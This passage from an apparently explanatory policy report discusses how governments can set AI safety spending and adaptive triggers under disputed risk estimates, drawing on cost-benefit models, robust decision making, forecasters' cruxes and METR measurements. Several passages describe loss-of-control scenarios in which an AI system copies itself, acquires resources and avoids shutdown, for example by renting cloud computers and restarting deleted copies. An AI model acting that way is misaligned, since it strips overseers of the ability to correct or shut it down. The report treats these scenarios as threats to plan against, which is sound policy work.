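| Baseline, with a risk of 1% | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Ten years becomes twenty | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

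Even in the baseline case, the spending leaves a risk of 0.67%, because half of the original 1% is beyond anyone's power to remove.

If the risk is low enough, the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce it too little to justify spending it. Jones gives a risk of 0.1% as an example. Solving his equation with the other baseline values gives a cut-off of about 0.24%.

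Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was zero in 13% of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

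The 8.1% figure is what governments would spend on average if each knew which simulation it was living in. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing, so it should look for the amount that does best on average across all the simulations, which could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

The model doesn't remove the disagreement about risk either. Jones's 1% covers about a decade, while the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% run to 2100. Spread evenly, those longer-term estimates are about 0.016% and 2.9% per decade. With Jones's other baseline values, the model's optimal spending is zero under the sceptics' estimate and about 27% of GDP under the concerned group's.

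The assumption about effectiveness is even less certain than the one about risk. Nobody has spent close to 1% of GDP on AI safety, and there may not be enough trained people or good projects to absorb it. Jones tries a wide range of values for effectiveness, but the range is itself a guess. His model is strong evidence that a 1% risk would justify very large spending if the spending were effective. For a finance ministry, the more urgent task may be to find out whether it is, by funding safety research in steps and checking what each step achieves.

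### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan instead of a prediction and look for the conditions in which the plan fails.

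Officials and the people affected first agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how a proposed plan performs. They use statistical methods to find the conditions under which the plan tends to fail. The officials revise the plan for those conditions, test it again, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the remaining trade-offs.

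In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, wrote a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested it in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which happened in about 120 of them. Only three of six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together: much less rain, less water seeping into the ground, and unusually large effects of climate change on imported water. Monitoring conditions and updating the plan every five years, without changing any of the first steps, cut failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also had more recycling and storage, and that version failed in 25 futures. Some of the agency's customers doubted that the climate was changing, but Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build agreement among them too.

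The method's use on terrorism insurance is closer to the AI problem, because the likelihood of a large attack was itself uncertain. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, it saved them money. Much of the answer therefore depended on an assumption unrelated to the terrorist threat. Congress renewed the guarantee.

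No comparable analysis of AI catastrophe seems to exist. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends the method for deciding which emergency capabilities governments should build. The method would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures or that give cheap protection in the worst ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also argues for the method, arguing that policies built on disputed forecasts end in deadlock or overconfidence, but proposes a public registry of companies' and agencies' emergency plans. Neither paper runs the simulations.

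A small version of the analysis, using the earlier invented example, shows what officials might learn. There are 16 possible futures, in which the risk is 0.12%, 2%, 10% or 20%, and the strict measure costs 40 or 80 units and removes half or three quarters of the risk. An option fails in a future if it does more than 20 units worse than the best option in that future. The results are as follows.

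| Option | Futures in which it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 8 of 16 | 110 |
| Light | 2 of 16 | 62 |
| Strict | 11 of 16 | 79.4 |

The light measure fails only when the risk is 20% and the strict measure would remove three quarters of it. Minimax regret now also favours the light measure, although it favoured the strict one when only the probability was uncertain. An official who wanted to improve on the light measure would study how well strict rules work and prepare them so that the government could introduce them quickly.

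The counts shouldn't be read as probabilities. If the analyst had listed five high-risk futures and one low-risk future, the strict measure would have looked much better. The method also still relies on some rough judgements about probability, because the analyst has to decide which futures are "plausible" enough to include. The conditions in which a plan fails are more useful than the number of failures, because they don't change when somebody adds more futures of the same kind.

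Analysts also lack a good model of AI risk. The water agency's analysts knew roughly how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody knows how a testing rule changes the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Analysts could start with a danger they understand better, such as cyberattacks, and run SaferAI's models thousands of times to see which defences work even when criminals get better AI than expected.

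### Whether underpreparing is the costlier mistake

Some people argue that governments should prepare for the worst because underpreparing does more harm than overpreparing. Sarma and colleagues make this comparison for the arrival of human-level AI. If it comes in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials may have to improvise rules in a crisis. If it doesn't come until 2050, governments will have trained experts and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but both would have been useful anyway.

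However, money and attention spent on a speculative danger aren't available for present problems. Early regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on openly released models may concentrate power in a few laboratories. Strict rules could also block AI tools that defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so these losses attract less attention than a disaster would. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because people can defend each additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

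In the invented example, the argument seems sound for cheap measures and much weaker for expensive ones. Choosing the light measure over doing nothing wastes 1.7 units if the risk is 0.12% and saves 48 if it is 20%, so the possible gain is 28 times the possible waste. Going from the light measure to the strict one wastes 37.4 units in the first case and saves 62 in the second, so the possible gain is less than twice the possible waste. A ban that costs 150 units and removes 90% of the risk would cost 110 units more than the strict measure and remove another 15% of the risk, so the risk would have to be above 73% to justify it. An official can therefore answer the objection about unlimited spending by comparing each measure with the next cheaper one, rather than with doing nothing.

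That answer fails if the loss is large enough. If a catastrophe caused a loss of a million units, the ban would be better than the strict measure at any risk above 0.07%, and even the sceptics would have to support it. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent can easily reach such a figure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending far more on catastrophic risks than governments do now. Jones reaches a similar conclusion without counting future generations.

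A legal version of the asymmetry argument has a different weakness, which is that it can justify acting without helping officials choose between a light measure and a strict one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which concerns dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, and finds that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential risk. Even if this is right, "regulating AI" could mean either of the measures in the example, or the ban.

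Proponents of the asymmetry argument also tend to assume that safety measures can only make people safer. Suppose the strict measure weakens defences or lets a less careful developer take the lead, adding two percentage points to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe. Its expected cost would rise by 20 units, and it would beat the light measure only if the original risk were above 11.6%. An official using the pooled estimate of 10.06% would therefore switch to the light measure. Hardly anyone could say confidently whether such a side effect was two percentage points or zero.

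Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if AI would help to cure diseases. In an earlier paper, Jones considered AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He found that people should accept a relatively large risk if such AI also reduced mortality. His case for safety spending is consistent with this finding because it assumes that AI development will continue. But a measure that slows AI therefore needs a stronger justification than one that makes AI safer without slowing it.

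Other countries' reactions can matter as much as side effects at home. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In some cases both do best by pausing, and in others both race even though they expect the race to end badly. In a third set of cases, the leading state pauses and the other tries to overtake it. The pause would then remove much less of the risk than the leading state's government expected, and might let its rival develop the technology first.

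The disputed probability comes back here as well. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a much simpler version of their model, racing brings a certain victory worth 1 unless catastrophe strikes, and pausing brings 0. If catastrophe costs K times as much as victory is worth, racing is worth

0.85 − 0.15K,

so a state should pause if K is above about 5.7. With a risk of 1.70%, K would have to be above 58. None of the survey results that Roussel and colleagues cite is 15%, and the mean estimate of extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 9%. Their model is a good guide to how one country's pause depends on another's, and a poor one to whether the risk today is high enough to justify it.

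Sarma and colleagues would settle the argument by prioritizing measures that are useful no matter when human-level AI arrives. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international cooperation. They class aggressive near-term safety requirements separately, because those make sense only if advanced AI is coming soon.

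This seems right, but testing an AI system makes it safer only if somebody acts on the result. Much of the value of such measures comes from better decisions later. In the invented example, an official who gives the two camps equal weight chooses the strict measure, at an expected cost of 65.2 units. If the official could find out before choosing which camp was right, the expected cost would fall to 45.6. The information would be worth up to 19.6 units, almost ten times the cost of the light measure, if it arrived in time for the government to use it.

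## Setting in advance what would change the policy

Learning which side is right helps a government only if it acts on what it learns. An adaptive policy makes this more likely by fixing the response before the information arrives. The government adopts the measures that most estimates support now, names the observations that would change each side's estimate, and decides what it will do after each one. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on this plan, because each side expects the evidence to support its view.

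### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the 2023 adversarial collaboration, give the example of two forecasters. Each has found an event that would change their mind and thinks it has a 20% chance of happening.

| | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
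| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their chances. These figures pass that check:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that at least half of the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be about 5% to 10% as valuable as learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

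That can be enough to change a policy, even if it may sound like very little. In the invented example with a light and a strict measure, the light one is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.8%, and the strict one is better when the risk is above 7.6%. The concerned forecaster wants the strict measure now and would switch to the light one if the event happened. The sceptic wants the light measure now and would drop it if the event didn't happen.

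The example also shows how much each answer is worth. At a risk of 6.2%, the light measure has an expected cost of 48.5 units and the strict one 55.5, so switching to the light measure saves the concerned forecaster 7 units. The chance of this is 20%, so the answer is worth 1.4 units. The sceptic has an 80% chance of saving about 1 unit, so the answer is worth 0.8. By contrast, a question that would move the concerned forecaster to either 15% or 35% is worth nothing for this choice, because the strict measure is best at both. Officials should therefore look for cruxes that could move a forecaster's estimate across a break-even point, even if other questions would move the estimates further.

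Cruxes are much worse at bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the best shared crux to narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This is partly because a crux can be expected to narrow a gap only when the two forecasters disagree about how likely the event is, unless the answer could reverse which of them is more worried. Suppose one event was the crux for both forecasters in the table. If it happened, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to less than 3, and if it didn't, the gap would grow to more than 29. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average gap would still be 24 points.

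A government that waits for the sides to converge will therefore probably wait a long time, but it can still use their cruxes. The best shared one was a finding by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It would raise the sceptics' median only from 0.12% to 1%, but that crosses 0.8%, so the typical sceptic would then accept the light measure. The concerned group's median would fall to 6%, below 7.6%, if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. A government could adopt the light measure for a few years, promise to make it permanent after the shutdown finding, and promise to stop preparing the strict one if the researchers changed their minds. (A law shouldn't name five people whose opinions decide it, since everyone with a stake would lobby them. A survey of a larger group would be safer.)

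A trigger that sceptics would take seriously is harder to find for the strict measure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can't consistently expect more than a 1.6% chance (0.12 / 7.6) of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 7.6%. If the strict measure has to wait until typical sceptics support it, those sceptics can be almost certain that it will never happen. Ministers have to decide beforehand whether they would act on weaker evidence.

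### Which measures should wait for evidence

In an April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues consider some measures useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Governments can start these without waiting for a trigger. The usefulness of other measures depends on the timing. Officials who wait to see what happens to jobs, for example, are assuming that advanced AI isn't coming soon. Officials who choose a measure of this kind should state their assumption and say when they will check it.

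Sarma and colleagues would also use different evidence for different policies. They tie security rules to demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Officials therefore need access to models before release. A laboratory demonstration isn't conclusive, though, because practical obstacles may still stop an attacker.

Basing labour policy on observed effects, such as job losses and changes in wages and productivity, seems reasonable if AI spreads through the economy over years. If AI quickly replaces a wide range of office work, retraining may not help, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. Even in the slower case, Sarma and colleagues point out, expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation. The government therefore needs to create the system for paying benefits early, even if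 it waits for evidence before paying them.

### Two triggers tested against late 2026

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise the assumption that advanced AI is far off: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Eight months later, it is hard to say whether either has happened.

METR measures AI progress on software by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 2.7 doublings from 12. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)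 gives a doubling time of four months, so on that trend AI would reach two weeks around the start of 2027. Starting from the top of the confidence interval gives March 2026, and starting from the bottom gives mid-2027.

The date also depends on how reliably a model must complete the tasks, which the sample trigger doesn't specify. In May, METR's figure for the length of tasks that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed 80% of the time was just over three hours. At the same rate of doubling, that figure wouldn't reach 80 hours until late 2027. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would therefore delay the trigger by nearly a year.

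Better measurement would help, but it is getting more expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. Measuring human times on 20 new two-week projects would mean paying professionals for at least 1,600 hours of work.

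The evidence on AI research is even more mixed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

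If both rates kept rising by the same number of points each month, the shorter tasks would pass 50% by the end of 2026 and the longer ones in March 2027. But this wouldn't mean that AI does half of OpenAI's research. If researchers gave agents only half of their work, a 46% success rate would mean that agents did 23% of all the work alone. The rate could even stay flat while automation increased, because researchers will hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. The success rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

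Evidence from Anthropic suggests much more automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. New ideas are only one cause of improvement, alongside more computing power, and researchers' labour is only one of the things needed to produce new ideas. She therefore estimates that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, they work faster by a factor of

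1 / (1 − s).

Automating half of the work gives a factor of 2, and automating 90% gives a factor of 10. If Cotra is right, Anthropic passed 50% some time ago.

AI has done less well at research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Someone who thinks AI research consists mainly of choosing what to study could reasonably say that AI has automated very little of it.

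Even a clear 50% wouldn't necessarily be alarming. Sarma and colleagues note that good ideas may be getting harder to find, so companies might need more automation just to maintain the pace of progress. A trigger based on that pace avoids this problem, and Anthropic already has one.

### When the measurement is close to the threshold

Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company also has to find it plausible that AI caused the speed-up. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97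 from one of the private figures. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The measurement is too imprecise to settle such a small disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate of 2. The factor also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average over earlier months. The fastest sustained rate in those months was presumably higher than the average, so using it as the baseline would lower the factor.

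A schedule should therefore state what happens when a measurement is uncertain, and the answer should depend on the cost of the response. Suppose that the risk is 20% if AI has crossed a threshold and 0.12% if it hasn't. In the invented example, the light measure wastes 1.7 units if it turns out to be unnecessary and saves 48 if it is needed. It is worth adopting once the chance that AI has crossed the threshold exceeds

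1.7 / (1.7 + 48) ≈ 3.4%.

Replacing the light measure with the strict one would either waste 37.4 units or save 62, so the switch would be worthwhile only if the chance of the saving exceeded about 38%. A government could tie both measures to the same threshold, introducing the light one when a crossing is possible and the strict one when there is substantial evidence for it.

Careful wording can prevent some other disputes. A reader of the 2023 study noticed that its best shared crux was ambiguous, because "avoiding shutdown" could mean two very different things. An AI system might rent computers from several cloud companies and restart its copies whenever someone deleted one, or it might have to break into secure private computing centres and hide there, which would be far harder. Officials can find such ambiguities by asking a sceptic and a worried expert whether each of the same ten imaginary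 cases would meet a draft trigger, then revise the wording where the two disagree.

### Evidence that only the companies have

A precise trigger is of little use if the government can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it withheld confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing the details might increase the danger, but it means everyone else has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

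Companies' own summaries can't replace access of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its questions and how it framed them.

Governments don't need companies to publish everything. Sarma and colleagues want companies to keep standardized records of the automation of their research, which they could later share with regulators or trusted evaluators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give Congress information from only one date, but a trigger requires regular figures, so a standing duty to report to officials in confidence would be more useful. The law could also specify what happens if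 a company refuses, for example by treating the threshold as crossed until the company shows otherwise.

### Slow reviews and moving thresholds

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and by about 70% between quarterly ones. Forecasts can also go out of date within months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour result, she considered her forecasts much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

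Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if advanced AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators continuously, as financial traders do. But frequent monitoring achieves little if the response takes two years to pass through parliament. To avoid that delay, parliament would have to grant the powers beforehand and let a named official use them when the trigger occurs.

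Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" with automatic responses, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which one will go off. They also observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. That history could equally support committing to responses in advance, since nobody had done so for those tests. A compromise is to set a default response that takes effect after, say, 60 days unless a minister publishes reasons for choosing another. The minister could still adapt the response to the circumstances, but would have to justify doing nothing.

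Companies can also change the promised response before anyone reaches the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures. Such a change may be justified, because a pause by one company could let a less careful one take the lead. Thresholds sometimes need correcting too, for instance when a test turns out to measure memorised answers. To separate corrections from excuses, a government could require anyone who changes a threshold to publish results under both the old and new versions for a year. It could also refuse to accept a change once a measurement is close to the threshold.

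### Preparing without ranking the dangers

Because triggers can fail in many ways, a government also needs to prepare for crises they miss. *Capability-Based Planning*, published in August 2026, proposes building capacities that would help in many crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

The planners begin with four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyberattacks. For each danger, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations. This forces them to consider cases they might otherwise overlook. By contrast, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorists would have helped in most of them.

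For each capability in each scenario, the planners then ask whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate on three-point scales how much it would achieve and how much harm it might do to others. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, they would ask who could order the cloud company to switch those computers off.

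In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, with no more than two ratings for each. The government would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with most of the capabilities might still fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%. The pilot is too small for its rankings to be reliable, but it shows that a government might choose different investments depending on whether it wants capabilities that are useful in most crises or decisive in a few.

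The British government's National Risk Register ranks risks by likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning*, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below one in 100,000. It also treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency.

The likelihood limit alone would exclude hardly any of the main estimates of AI risk. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 64,000 a year when spread evenly over the years to 2100. The expert panel's 0.3% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 is about one in 1,500 a year. The two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle, because someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would put the risk before 2029 at close to zero.

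Covid-19 exposed a more basic weakness in ranking risks by likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so officials rightly expected a pandemic. But they had prepared for a particular kind, and their plans didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The government now also tests its response capabilities directly, and in 2026 it assessed all 23 of them. According to *Capability-Based Planning*, this testing is the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

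Planning by capability still requires some judgements of likelihood. If every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios also decides how much each danger matters. A finance ministry also needs some idea of the risk to set the budget, and the method gives it no way to decide when to spend more. Likelihood estimates seem better suited to deciding how much to spend on AI preparedness as a whole, and capability planning to deciding what to buy. Some first steps cost very little. A government could name the institution that would lead the response to each type of AI crisis, and check that its officials know whom to call at the AI companies and in allied governments.
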